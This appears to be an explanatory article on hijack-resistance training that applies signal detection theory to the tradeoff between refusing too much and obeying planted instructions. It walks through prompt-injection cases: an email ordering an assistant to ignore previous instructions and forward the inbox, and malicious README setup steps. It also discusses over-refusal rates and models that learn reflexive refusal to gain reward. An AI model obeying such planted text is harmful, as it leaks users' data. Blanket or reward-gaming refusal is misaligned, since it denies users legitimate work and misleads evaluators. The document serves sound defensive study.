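# The tradeoff between refusing too much and complying too much in hijack-resistance training

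## What hijack-resistance training is and the two ways it can go wrong

Hijack-resistance training teaches a language model not to follow instructions from sources that have no authority over its task. It matters most for agents, which are systems built on a language model that can act on someone's behalf by opening files, reading web pages and sending messages. Much of what an agent reads comes from strangers. If the agent carries out an order in a stranger's text, the stranger has hijacked it. Security researchers usually call this attack prompt injection, a term from 2022. They call it indirect prompt injection when the attacker never addresses the system and only leaves text where the system will read it. *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) gave an early account of the indirect form, with demonstrations on Bing Chat and other systems.

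The training can go wrong in two ways. The model may still obey planted instructions, or it may refuse instructions it should follow. A developer who pushes hard to reduce one error can easily increase the other.

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an email assistant that can read, send and forward messages. Its user asks it to read the latest email, in which Bob suggests meeting at 10am and then adds, in capitals, an order to ignore previous instructions and forward every email in the inbox to his address. A hijacked assistant starts forwarding the emails, though the user never asked it to.

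### Why models are vulnerable

The assistant receives the developer's setup text, the user's request and Bob's email as a single block of text. NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), a technical blog post from the US standards institute, traces hijacking to this lack of separation between trusted instructions and outside data.

Older software had a similar problem, SQL injection, which David C (2025), a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compares with prompt injection in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a field on a web page, and the database runs them. Programmers largely fixed this by passing the visitor's text in a form that the database never interprets as a command. Language models have no equivalent fix, because a model predicts the next token (a word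 or piece of a word) from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. Training can make a model favour some parts of that text over others, but in David C's view this only adds a distinction that the underlying technology lacks, and he thinks the vulnerability may never be fully removed. If he is right, training changes how often a model goes wrong but can't guarantee that it never does, so the sensible questions are about rates.

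### The instruction hierarchy

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI compared the models of the time to an operating system in which every program runs with full privileges. They proposed ranking messages by source, with the higher source prevailing in a conflict. The system message, which the application's developer writes, ranks first, followed by the user's messages and then the outputs of tools, such as search results or the text of an email. OpenAI later separated its own system messages from those of developers, so *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) uses the order system, developer, user, tool.

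Others had already proposed training models to ignore every instruction in the input they process. Wallace and colleagues wanted a more selective approach, so they divided lower-level instructions into aligned and misaligned ones. The model should follow aligned instructions, which share the goals of the levels above them, such as a customer telling a car-sales bot to speak Spanish. Misaligned instructions either oppose those goals ("sell me a car for $1") or are unrelated to them, such as a request for the same bot to explain the Navier–Stokes equation.

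To build training data for aligned instructions, the team split a request such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" into pieces, placed them at different levels, and trained the model to give the answer it would have given to the whole request. For misaligned instructions, it trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower-level instruction. After this training, GPT-3.5 Turbo resisted attacks better on all the main tests, by up to 63%, and by up to 34% on kinds of attack that the team had left out of the training.

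As a shortcut, Wallace and colleagues assumed that *every* instruction in the output of web browsing and other tools was misaligned. This is correct for Bob's email but wrong whenever a tool output contains an instruction worth following. They listed the assumption among the things to refine.

Guo and colleagues state the ranking more formally. Start with B₀, the set of all possible responses, and go down the levels from the top. Let Cᵢ be the set of responses that satisfy the instructions at level i. Then

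Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if the two sets overlap, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ if they do not.

The model follows a lower-level instruction only if it can do so without breaking a higher one. Bob's order shows that compatibility is not quite enough. The assistant could both read out the email and forward the inbox, so a literal reading permits the hijack unless some higher rule forbids the forwarding. Wallace and colleagues avoid this by counting unrelated instructions as misaligned. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published account of how its models should behave, gives tool outputs and quoted text no authority by default, though a user or developer can delegate some to them. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) has a similar rule that the model should treat instructions in an email that a user shares as information, and take their presence into account when deciding how to serve the people it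 works for.

### The four outcomes

From here on, resisting an instruction means not acting on it, whether the assistant refuses, ignores it and carries on, or stops. An instruction can be an attack or legitimate, and the assistant can resist it or act on it, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | The assistant resists | The assistant acts |
|---|---|---|
| Attack: the user only wants to hear the latest email, and Bob orders the assistant to forward the whole inbox | Hit: the inbox stays private | Miss: Bob gets every email |
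| Legitimate case: the user wants the assistant to settle the meeting with Bob, and Bob asks for a reply confirming 10am | False alarm: Bob gets no reply and the user has to step in | Correct compliance: the assistant confirms the meeting |

The hit rate is the share of attacks that the model resists. The false-alarm rate is the share of legitimate cases that it wrongly resists, most often by declining something it should have done (over-refusal).

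A hit often shouldn't look like a refusal. The best response to Bob's email is to report that he wants to meet at 10am and forward nothing. In Wallace and colleagues' approach, the model should ignore a misaligned instruction where possible and refuse only when there is no other way to proceed. In one of their tests, the model was asked to translate a text into Spanish, and the text was an order to output a function call and nothing else. The trained model translated the order. A grader that searched for phrases like "I can't help with that" would have marked this as a failure, and would have given full marks to an assistant that declined to open Bob's email.

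Counting completed hijacks, by contrast, doesn't detect an agent that refuses too much. In the tests that NIST describes, each scenario pairs a legitimate user task with a malicious planted one, and an agent counts as hijacked if it completes the planted task. An agent that stops working at the first odd sentence therefore scores as well as one that ignores the planted task and finishes the user's task, so the tester also has to check whether the user's task was completed.

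A model that ignores an attack without mentioning it also leaves the user unaware of the attempt. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) tested Llama 3.3 70B and SecAlign, a version of Llama with extra training against injection. Both models were given about 4,300 emails with planted instructions and asked to summarise the mail and flag anything suspicious. Neither sent any unauthorised emails, but Llama flagged 89.8% of the attacks and SecAlign only 54.6%, so SecAlign's users would have been told about far fewer of them. OpenAI gives an example of better conduct, in which a user pastes in an article that ends with an order to search the user's mail for social security numbers and forward them. The assistant writes the summary the user wanted, then asks whether the last line was intentional.

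### Legitimate cases that resemble attacks

Some harmless text causes false alarms because it is about attacks or shares their vocabulary. For example, a colleague might warn the user about Bob and quote his message in full. *InjecGuard* (2024) documented this problem in detectors, which are separate models that screen text for planted instructions. Some had learned to classify text as malicious just because it contained words such as "ignore". *InjecGuard* also introduced NotInject, a test set of harmless texts that contain such trigger words. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), one detector flagged none of these texts, while another, Granite, flagged 1.77% of those with one trigger word and 10.62% of those with three.

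Ordinary data also contains many harmless instructions, such as a web page's prompt to click for the score or a sign-up form's instruction to enter the code just sent by email. *RAISED* (2026) uses the sign-up example to argue that an agent that ignores every instruction in its tool outputs also fails, because it cannot finish the task. *AgentWatcher* (2026), a monitor that judges text by written rules, exempts benign instructions that the user's task requires, which only works if the monitor can identify that task.

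The hardest cases are those where the user has told the model to follow someone else's instructions. Software projects usually come with a README, a file that explains how to install and run them. If a user asks a coding agent to set up a project, the agent has to follow the README's steps to succeed. OpenAI treats this as implicit delegation, meaning that the user's request gives the file some authority. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) describes how Claude Code and Codex CLI go further by placing a project's instruction file inside a user message, which gives the file a user's authority, while the code itself arrives as tool output, which has less.

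Attackers can exploit the same expectation. *You Told Me to Do It* (2026) collected 500 README files from GitHub and planted malicious instructions in the requirements and setup sections, where readers expect to find commands. The attack then has the same form and location as a legitimate step, so the model has to judge what the step would do and whether the user would want it. OpenAI advises that the model ignore instructions that are clearly unrelated to the task and follow those that are clearly intended and low in risk. If an instruction may be intended but could do serious damage, the model should ask. Otherwise, it should make its best guess and state the assumption prominently.

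Sometimes an assistant cannot tell from the text alone whether to act on it. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian wrote thousands of work emails and gave each to an email assistant twice, once for a user who wanted only a summary, so the assistant should have sent nothing, and once for a user who wanted replies sent. Llama replied in over 97% of the cases where it should have, but also in about half of those where it should not have. With SecAlign's extra training, it replied in between 85% and 88% of the cases where it should not have.

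The two researchers' general conclusion, which they call informal, is that no fixed policy can stop every attack that relies on a forged claim without also blocking some genuine requests. Suppose an email asks for a travel refund and claims that the department head has approved it. Rejecting all such claims blocks the true ones, while accepting them lets forged ones through. The argument applies only when the agent can't check the claim. An agent that can look up the approval or ask the user can do better, though every question takes up the user's time.

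### Hijacks and harmful requests

Resisting a hijack is different from refusing a user's harmful request because it depends on who gave the instruction. If the user asks the assistant to forward an inbox, it should normally comply, perhaps after confirming. If a third party plants a request to add a link to the answer, the assistant should disregard it, even though the request may be trivial. When a user asks for help with a violent crime, the problem is the content of the request, not the user's authority. OpenAI accordingly lists being misled by a third party and following harmful instructions as separate risks.

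Hijack-resistance training can also change what a model refuses. Wallace and colleagues deliberately left out examples of jailbreaks, the prompts users write to get around a model's safety rules, yet resistance to jailbreaks rose by over 30%. They took this as a sign that the model had learned the instruction hierarchy. The model may also have become more likely to refuse anything that looked odd, which could explain part of the increase. Their over-refusal tests give this explanation some support. The trained model did nearly as well as the untrained baseline on most of them, but it did worse on harmless requests worded like jailbreaks and on innocent questions about the system message. Both of those test sets were built to detect over-refusal, and the team did not expect a noticeable effect in ordinary use.

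### Why one number is not enough

An assistant that refuses everything would block all of 100 attacks (100 hits), but it would also refuse all of 100 legitimate requests (100 false alarms), making it useless. A benchmark made up only of attacks would still rank it at the top. Wallace and colleagues described a milder version of this problem, in which a model that never followed lower-level text would be safe from injection but much worse at following instructions.

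A model in training can drift the same way, because refusing is an easy way to earn reward. Guo and colleagues give the example of a model that learns to refuse whenever it sees a password, which passes any test of whether it keeps passwords secret. To catch this, they changed the system message to say that the password is *not* confidential, so the user's request for it no longer conflicts with the system message and refusal counts as a failure.

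Even on its own, the hit rate is less reliable than it looks, because it depends on the attacks used. NIST reports that when US and British government testers wrote new attacks for a Claude 3.5 Sonnet model released in October 2024, the success rate of the strongest attack rose from 11% to 81%, with no change to the model. Willison (2024) had made the same complaint about improved scores in general, writing in a post on *The Instruction Hierarchy* that an adversary who meets a better defence tries harder.

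Suppose training raises a model's hit rate from 80% to 95% on a fixed set of attacks. If its false-alarm rate stays at 2%, the model has probably become better at telling Bob's order from a genuine request. If false alarms rise to 30%, much or all of the gain may come from a greater tendency to resist any instruction. Distinguishing these cases requires both rates, which signal detection theory converts into one measure of how well the model recognizes attacks and another of how readily it resists.

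## Theory: separating the ability to recognise attacks from the readiness to resist

Statisticians and psychologists who studied perception developed the modern form of signal detection theory almost simultaneously in the early 1950s, as Wixted recounts in *Signal Detection Theory* (2026). A typical experiment played a faint tone on some trials and nothing on others, and the listener had to say whether each trial contained a tone. A listener who always says yes never misses a tone, much as an assistant that refuses everything never misses an attack. Green and Swets (1966) gave the most influential early account in *Signal detection theory and psychophysics*. The textbook *Detection Theory*, by Hautus, Macmillan and Creelman, covers sensitivity and response bias in separate chapters.

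The same problem turned up outside the laboratory. In 1949 the president of the Radiological Society of North America pointed out that radiologists sometimes disagreed about the same X-ray. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) attributes part of this disagreement to some radiologists needing less evidence than others before they called an image abnormal. Factory inspectors also tend to catch fewer faulty items as a shift goes on, usually because they become more reluctant to reject an item, not because they see less well. The distinction matters because a remedy that changes how much evidence people require may do nothing to improve how well they see, and vice versa.

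### Evidence and a threshold

Suppose each instruction the email assistant reads gives it some evidence that the instruction is an attack. Bob's order to forward the inbox gives a lot, and a request to confirm 10am gives little. The evidence comes from many features, including the wording, where the text appears and whether the step would help with the user's task. The theory combines these features into a single number, the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable that set of features is among attacks than among legitimate cases. *Indices of Discrimination or Diagnostic Accuracy* (Swets, 1986) notes that this is how evidence with many dimensions fits on one axis.

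Legitimate cases and attacks both vary in how suspicious they look. A colleague's warning that quotes Bob in full looks more suspicious than an ordinary request, while a malicious step in the setup section of a README may look innocent. The evidence therefore forms two overlapping distributions, one for legitimate cases and a higher one for attacks. The assistant resists when the evidence exceeds a threshold. The hit rate is the share of the attack distribution above the threshold, and the false-alarm rate is the share of the legitimate distribution above it.

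Stanislaw and Todorov give a worked example with two normal (bell-shaped) distributions. Applied to hijacking, their example gives legitimate cases a mean of 0 and attacks a mean of 2, each with a standard deviation of 1. With the threshold at 0.5, the assistant resists 93.32% of attacks and 30.85% of legitimate cases. At 1, halfway between the means, the figures are 84% and 16%, and at 2 they are 50% and about 2%. Moving the threshold always changes both rates in the same direction, so the only way to resist more attacks and fewer legitimate cases is to reduce the overlap between the distributions.

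### The two measures

An outside observer sees only the two rates and has to work back to the distributions using the function z. For a share p, z(p) is the point on a standard normal curve with a share p of the area to its left, measured in standard deviations from the mean. For example, z(0.50) = 0, z(0.84) is about 1, z(0.16) is about −1 and z(0.98) is about 2.05. In Excel, the function is NORM.S.INV.

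In the worked case, z(0.3085) = −0.5, which places the threshold half a standard deviation above the mean of the legitimate cases. Since z(0.9332) = 1.5, the threshold is also one and a half standard deviations below the mean of the attacks. The means must then be 2 apart. This distance is the sensitivity, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"). With H for the hit rate and FA for the false-alarm rate,

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

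c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]

A d′ of 0 means the assistant cannot distinguish attacks from legitimate cases at all. The criterion, c, is the distance of the threshold from the midpoint between the two means. c is 0 when the assistant favours neither response, negative when the assistant leans towards resisting and positive when it leans towards acting. Here c = −0.5. Some papers omit the minus sign in the formula for c, which reverses its sign.

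In one memory experiment, the hit and false-alarm rates varied widely with the threshold while d′ stayed nearly constant. *Rating Experiment* (Tan and Pizlo, 2005) analyses the data, which come from Macmillan and Creelman's textbook. People judged whether they had seen an item before and said how sure they were, so the same answers can be scored with a strict threshold (counting an item as recognised only if they were certain) or a loose one. Converted from z to percentages, the hit rate rises from 13% at the strictest of five thresholds to 94% at the loosest, and the false-alarm rate rises from 2% to 70%. Across that range, d′ stays between 0.88 and 1.05, while c falls from 1.58 to −1.05.

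### A lower threshold and a real improvement

Suppose a model resists 80% of attacks and 2% of legitimate cases before training, and 95% of attacks afterwards. Its d′ before training is 0.84 + 2.05 = 2.90, allowing for rounding. If training only lowered the threshold, d′ is still 2.90, so z(FA) is 1.64 − 2.90 = −1.25 and the false-alarm rate has risen to 10.6%. If the false-alarm rate is still 2%, d′ has risen to 3.70. The table compares these two outcomes on the measures that developers usually report.

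| | Before training | After: lower threshold only | After: better recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 80% | 95% | 95% |
| False-alarm rate | 2% | 10.6% | 2% |
| d′ | 2.90 | 2.90 | 3.70 |
| c | 0.61 | −0.20 | 0.20 |
| Attack success rate | 20% | 5% | 5% |
| Accuracy, if half the test cases are attacks | 89.0% | 92.2% | 96.5% |
| F1, if half are attacks | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Accuracy, if a tenth are attacks | 96.2% | 90.0% | 97.7% |
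| F1, if a tenth are attacks | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.89 |

The attack success rate is just the share of misses, so it falls from 20% to 5% either way.

Accuracy, the share of all cases handled correctly, does include false alarms, but how much they count relative to misses depends on how common attacks are in the test set. If half the cases are attacks, the lower threshold raises accuracy by about three points, which a developer could easily report as better recognition. If one case in ten is an attack, the same change lowers accuracy by six points. Swets objected to accuracy because of this dependence on how often each kind of case occurs. F1 has the same defect because it is the harmonic mean of the hit rate and precision, the share of resisted cases that really were attacks, and precision depends on how common attacks are.

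Subtracting the false-alarm rate from the hit rate removes the dependence on the mix of cases, but the result still depends on the threshold. The difference rises from 0.78 to 0.84 when the threshold drops, so the more suspicious model still looks better. Wixted gives an example in which the person with the lower threshold looks worse. One person recognises 84% of the faces in a memory test and wrongly claims to recognise 16% of new ones, and another has rates of 98% and 50%. The first is right 84% of the time and the second 74%, yet d′ is 2 for both. Wixted argues more broadly that every accuracy score calculated from one pair of rates relies on some theory of how people decide, even when the researcher thinks of it as a plain count.

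A lower criterion c does not by itself mean more over-refusal. In the last column of the table, c falls from 0.61 to 0.20, although the model wrongly resists exactly as many legitimate cases as before. This happens because c is measured from the midpoint between the legitimate cases and the attacks. The threshold has stayed in the same place relative to the legitimate cases, but the attacks have moved further away from them, which shifts the midpoint. To measure over-refusal, a developer should look at the false-alarm rate.

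### The ROC curve and the area under it

Each threshold gives a model one pair of rates, called an operating point. Plotting hit rate against false-alarm rate for every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. For a model that guesses, the two rates are equal and the curve follows the diagonal. Better recognition bows the curve further towards the top left corner, where the model would resist every attack and nothing else. Lowering the threshold moves the operating point up and to the right along the same curve.

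The area under the curve (AUC) summarises all the points at once. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect recognition. Green and Swets showed that it also has a concrete meaning, whatever the shape of the distributions. If someone draws one attack and one legitimate case at random, the area is the probability that the attack carries more evidence. When the two distributions are normal and equally wide,

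AUC = Φ(d′ / √2)

where Φ is the reverse of z and turns standard deviations back into a share. A d′ of 2 gives an area of 0.92. In the table's example, better recognition takes the area from 0.98 to 0.996.

Drawing the curve requires several operating points. Wixted describes testing one person three times, with instructions to be lenient, neutral or strict. Similarly, a language model can be run on the same cases with system messages that ask for more or less caution. Asking for confidence ratings instead takes fewer runs. A six-level scale gives five points from one run, because each boundary between levels can serve as a threshold.

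An agent's suspicion ratings, though, may not reflect the evidence that governs its actions. SecAlign, for example, obeyed none of the planted instructions in the test described earlier but failed to flag many of them. Research on people also gives reason for caution about ratings. According to Kornbrot (2005), in *Signal Detection Theory, the Approach of Choice*, sensitivity generally stays constant when experimenters change people's incentives between separate conditions, but when they collect ratings, it tends to vary somewhat with the level of confidence.

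### When a rate is 0% or 100%

A good model often makes no mistakes of one kind on a small test. The formulas then give no finite result, because z(0) is minus infinity and z(1) is plus infinity. A model that raises no false alarms in 50 cases would probably raise some in a longer test.

The usual repair is the log-linear correction. Add 0.5 to the number of hits and 0.5 to the number of false alarms, add 1 to the number of attacks and 1 to the number of legitimate cases, and then calculate the rates:

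H = (hits + 0.5) / (attacks + 1)

FA = (false alarms + 0.5) / (legitimate cases + 1)

*Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects on estimated values* (Hautus, 1995) compares the log-linear correction with the other common rule, which changes only the extreme rates and replaces 0 with 1/(2N), where N is the number of cases. Hautus simulated thousands of experiments with known values of d′ and 20 to 400 trials each. The log-linear estimates were generally closer to the true values and, on average, always fell below them, while the 1/(2N) rule could err in either direction. Advocates of the log-linear correction apply it to every result, including those with no extreme rates, to treat all models the same way.

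Neither rule adds information that the test did not collect. Suppose a model resists 95 of 100 attacks and none of 50 legitimate cases. With the correction, d′ is 3.94. If the model resists none of 500 legitimate cases, d′ is 4.69. The observed rates are the same, so the extra 0.75 comes entirely from the larger number of legitimate cases. Comparisons of d′ between models should therefore use the same number of cases for each model. Hautus also found that the bias grows as the threshold moves away from neutral, so if training has made a model extremely suspicious, part of an apparent fall in d′ may be due to the correction. When many results are at the extremes, Wixted advises changing the test, since it is probably too easy or too short.

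### When attacks vary more than legitimate cases

So far we have assumed that both distributions have the same width. Stanislaw and Todorov warn that this assumption is often doubtful and that it can't be checked from one pair of rates. We have reason to doubt it here because attacks range from crude orders in capitals to setup steps that look like any other, while an office worker's everyday mail may well be more uniform.

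Plotting z(H) against z(FA) turns the ROC curve for two normal distributions into a straight line. Its slope is the standard deviation of the legitimate cases divided by that of the attacks. If the two are equal, the slope is 1, and a slope of 0.7 means that the attacks' standard deviation is about 1.4 times as large. *Form of Empirical ROCs in Discrimination and Diagnostic Tasks* (Swets, 1986) covers curves from experiments on vision, memory and animal learning, and from fields such as medical imaging, weather forecasting and lie detection, but none from language models. Straight lines fitted these curves well, with slopes mostly between 0.5 and 1.5.

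Consider a model whose curve is

z(H) = 2 + 0.7 z(FA)

At a false-alarm rate of 2%, the model's hit rate is 71% and d′ is about 2.62. At a false-alarm rate of 20%, its hit rate is 92% and d′ is about 2.25. Only the threshold has moved along the same curve, but a developer who measured one point before training and one after would conclude that recognition had got worse. A slope above 1 would lead to the opposite mistake. If the slope were 1.3, the same increase in false alarms would raise d′ by 0.36, and a model that had only lowered its threshold would seem to have got better at recognising attacks.

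This affects the example at the end of the previous section, in which false alarms rise to 30%. With only two points, we can't tell whether the model lost sensitivity or moved along a single curve. The formula gives a fall in d′ from 2.90 to 2.17, which suggests a loss of sensitivity, but a line with a slope of 0.53 passes through both points, and that slope is just inside the range Swets found.

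Comparing results at equal false-alarm rates avoids the difficulty. If a model's hit rate rises from 80% to 95% while its false-alarm rate stays at 2%, the two points can't lie on the same curve, because a curve has only one hit rate for each false-alarm rate. The same is true if hits go up while false alarms go down. Apart from sampling error, either result shows better recognition on that test, whatever the shape of the distributions, and is the most convincing evidence available from two single points.

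In other cases the best option is to measure several points and fit the line. The area under the fitted curve is then

AUC = Φ(intercept / √(1 + slope²))

which is 0.95 for the curve above. Swets recommended this measure over d′. It has done well in at least one dispute since. Balakrishnan and colleagues had argued that the standard measures of sensitivity and bias were fatally flawed, and Kornbrot reanalysed data from one of Balakrishnan's own experiments, with four participants. The measures based on area proved the most consistent.

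The area is still an imperfect guide for choosing a model to deploy, because it averages over every threshold, including those that would make the assistant unusable. A second model with equally wide distributions and a d′ of 2.32 also has an area of 0.95, but at a false-alarm rate of 1% it stops only 50% of attacks, compared with 64% for the first model. A developer who cannot accept more than 1% false alarms should compare hit rates at that level rather than rely on the area.

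### Does a language model have a threshold?

A separate detector usually produces a score, and its developer picks the cut-off. An email assistant only writes text and calls tools. Nobody can identify a quantity that it compares with a threshold, and there may not be one.

Stanislaw and Todorov point out that in most of the tasks psychologists study, the experimenter cannot see the evidence behind a decision. Only the person deciding knows how loud a tone seemed or how guilty a defendant appeared. Signal detection theory infers the person's threshold from the pattern of responses, without having to find it in the brain. The theory can describe a language model in the same way if changes that affect only caution, such as a different system message, move the model's results along one smooth curve rather than scattering them.

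The pattern could also fail if recognition is all or nothing, as some psychologists have proposed, so that people either detect the signal or guess. The ROC would then consist of straight lines on ordinary axes, and d′ would vary with the amount of guessing. The curves that Swets collected are evidence against this in people, but we can only assume the same of language models until someone measures their curves.

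A more practical difficulty is that a model may have different thresholds for different tasks. Suppose its threshold for resisting is high for email, giving 80% hits and 2% false alarms, and low for code, giving 98% hits and 20% false alarms. Its d′ is 2.90 for each task. Combining equal numbers of both gives rates of 89% and 11%, and a d′ of only 2.45. Training that only evened out the two thresholds could bring the combined d′ back to 2.90, which would look like better recognition. Random variation in the threshold from one run to the next also lowers d′, and Kornbrot notes that a simple two-choice experiment cannot distinguish this variation from noisy evidence. So d′ measures how reliably a model's *behaviour* separates attacks from legitimate cases, which depends partly on how consistent its thresholds are. Calculating d′ separately for each kind of task removes at least the effect of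 differences between tasks.

Some hits also occur without the model recognising the attack. If the assistant tries to forward the inbox but gets the command wrong, Bob receives nothing and the tester may record a hit. Training that made the model worse at using the mail tool would therefore raise both the hit rate and d′, unless the legitimate cases needed the same tool. To avoid this, the attack cases and the legitimate cases should require similar actions.

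### Attackers who adapt

In a psychology experiment, the experimenter controls the signal, such as a tone, whereas attackers study the model and rewrite their text until an attack succeeds. In the theory's terms, they shift the attack distribution down towards the legitimate one.

The effect can be large. In the NIST tests described earlier, the new attacks cut the hit rate against the strongest attack from 89% to 19%. The false-alarm rate does not depend on the attacks, so d′ falls by 2.1 whatever that rate is. The value of c also rises by about 1.05, as if the model had become readier to act, though the model had not changed. Both measures depend on the hit rate, which the attacker partly controls.

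The theory can't predict what a determined attacker will achieve, and a high d′ on a fixed set of attacks doesn't guarantee security. But testers can use the theory to measure what a training run changed, by giving the model the same attacks before and after. If they developed those attacks against the old model, the new one may resist them only because they no longer suit it. A fair comparison therefore also needs fresh attacks, written with equal effort against each version. The false-alarm rate is steadier evidence, because attackers can affect how the model treats the user's genuine mail only indirectly, when the developer responds to better attacks by lowering the threshold.

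### A score for a model and a test set together

Kornbrot describes sensitivity as depending on the participant's ability and the task's difficulty. A reader therefore learns little about a language model from a d′ of 3 without also knowing which attacks and legitimate cases the model faced.

Legitimate test cases affect d′ as much as attacks do. The Granite detector raised six times as many false alarms on harmless texts with three trigger words as on those with one. At any hit rate, that change in the harmless texts lowers d′ by 0.86, slightly more than the improvement in the table above. A developer who tests on bland office mail can thus report a much higher sensitivity than one who includes security warnings and quoted attacks, even if both use the same model. Sensitivity figures can therefore be compared between two versions of a model tested on identical cases, but not between different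 papers.

An average over a mixed test set can also hide cases where training cannot help the assistant tell attacks from legitimate requests, such as the travel-refund email. If a forged claim of approval reads exactly like a true one and the assistant cannot check it, the two distributions coincide, d′ is 0, and more training on such emails can only move the threshold.

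## Theory: choosing the threshold from base rates and costs

A model's sensitivity determines which pairs of hit rate and false-alarm rate it can reach. Choosing among those pairs also requires knowing how common attacks are and how bad each kind of error is. *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* gives the example of a commuter who looks out of the window each morning, drives if it looks like rain and cycles if it doesn't. A commuter who lives in a wet city, or is wearing a good suit, should drive at the sight of a smaller cloud, even if they are no better at predicting rain.

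Choosing the threshold requires knowing both the base rate and how serious each kind of error is. Kaivanto and Steel (2019) apply signal detection theory to a debate among philosophers about whether moral values should affect how much evidence scientists demand. They conclude that nobody can set the threshold from the seriousness of the errors without also knowing the base rate.

### The rule for least expected cost

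Suppose the email assistant has read an instruction, and the probability that it is an attack is q. Acting on it has an expected cost of q × (cost of a miss). Resisting it has an expected cost of (1 − q) × (cost of a false alarm). Resisting is therefore cheaper when

q > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives this threshold for two-way decisions in general, and *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs* (Hermon, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) applies it to prompt injection. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the assistant should resist any instruction with more than a 1 in 1,001 chance of being harmful, even one that is 99.8% likely to be harmless.

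The probability q depends on the evidence and on the base rate p. By Bayes' theorem, the odds of an attack after reading the instruction are the odds beforehand, p/(1 − p), multiplied by the likelihood ratio. Putting this into the inequality gives a rule for the evidence itself. Resist when

likelihood ratio > [(1 − p)/p] × [cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss]

The right-hand side is usually written β. It is higher when attacks are rarer and lower when misses do more harm. The best threshold is where the curves of the two distributions cross, once each curve is scaled by how often its cases occur and how much is at stake in them. *Stimulus uncertainty and relative reward rates determine adaptive responding in perceptual decision-making* uses this crossing point as the standard for judging how well animals adapt their choices to rewards.

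If both distributions are normal and equally wide, the rule also gives the criterion. With legitimate cases centred on 0 and attacks on d′, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio at a point x works out as d′ × (x − d′/2), which is d′ times the distance from the midpoint. That distance is c, so the best criterion is

c = ln(β) / d′

### What the rule recommends when attacks are rare

*PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025) points out that there is often far more harmless traffic than injected text. Suppose that eight cases in a million are attacks (p = 0.000008) and that a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms. Then the threshold β is 124,999/1,000, or about 125, and its natural logarithm is 4.83.

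For a model with a d′ of 2.5, the best criterion is 4.83/2.5 = 1.93. At that point the model resists 25% of attacks and 0.07% of legitimate cases. With a d′ of 3.2, the best criterion is 1.51, and the model resists 54% of attacks and 0.09% of legitimate cases.

The weaker model lets three in four attacks through, but the alternatives cost more. In a million cases, it misses six of the eight attacks and raises 733 false alarms, for a total cost equal to about 6,750 false alarms. A model that acted on everything would miss all eight attacks, at a cost equal to 8,000 false alarms. Lowering the weaker model's threshold until it caught 95% of attacks would produce about 196,000 false alarms, and the total cost would be about 25 times that of acting on everything.

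A developer can make a similar check without assuming anything about the distributions. An operating point is better than never resisting only if the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate exceeds β. The untrained model in the earlier comparison, with 80% hits and 2% false alarms, has a ratio of 40, so with β at 125 its users would be better off if it never resisted anything. The same test applies to a move between two operating points, using the changes in the rates. Lowering that model's threshold raised its hit rate by 15 points and its false-alarm rate by 8.6 points, a ratio of about 1.75. At this base rate, the change helps only if a miss is more than about 71,000 times as bad as a false alarm.

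If a miss is as bad as 100,000 false alarms instead of 1,000, as it might be when an inbox leaks, β falls to 1.25, and the best threshold for the model with a d′ of 3.2 gives 94% hits and 4.7% false alarms. The right threshold therefore depends heavily on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, and reasonable estimates of that ratio could differ by a factor of 100.

### The base-rate fallacy in intrusion detection

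Researchers building systems to detect network break-ins faced this problem long before language models. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, begins with a medical example. A test is 99% accurate for both the sick and the healthy, and one person in 10,000 has the disease. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because false positives among the many healthy people far outnumber the sick. The base-rate fallacy is ignoring how rare the disease is when interpreting a positive result.

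Axelsson then imagines a small office network that produces a million log records a day. Two intrusions a day affect ten records each, so the base rate is 2 in 100,000. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be genuine. With a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be. The detection rate matters much less. At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, lowering the detection rate from 100% to 70% reduces the genuine share only from 66% to 58%. Axelsson concludes that false alarms limit the usefulness of such systems more than missed intrusions do.

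*Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems* (Ulvila and Gaffney, 2003) uses simulated traffic at a US Air Force base, in which 43 of 660,000 sessions were intrusions, and assumes that a missed intrusion costs 500 times as much as a false alarm. The best setting of one detector caught 72% of intrusions with a false-alarm rate of 0.015%. Measured in units of the cost of one false alarm, its expected cost was 0.009 per session, compared with 0.033 for ignoring the detector. With the same costs, an administrator should ignore every alarm if fewer than about 7 sessions in 100 million were intrusions, and treat every session as an intrusion if more than 0.71% were.

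The two approaches can disagree. At the best threshold for the model with a d′ of 3.2, only about one resisted case in 220 is an attack. Axelsson would consider that hopeless, because studies of people running power stations and mills suggest that most stop trusting an alarm before half of its warnings are false. But this concern applies to alarms that a person has to read. When an assistant sets instructions aside without alerting anyone, no one has to keep trusting its warnings, and what matters is the harm done by ignoring about 219 legitimate instructions for each attack resisted.

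### How training sets a threshold without a dial

A language model learns when to resist from its training examples and rewards, so its developer sets the threshold indirectly, often without meaning to.

Suppose that a share b of the training cases are attacks and that training finds the behaviour with the highest average reward. That behaviour follows the rule above, with b in place of the base rate and the training penalties in place of the costs. The learned threshold is therefore

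β = [(1 − b)/b] × [penalty for a false alarm / penalty for a miss]

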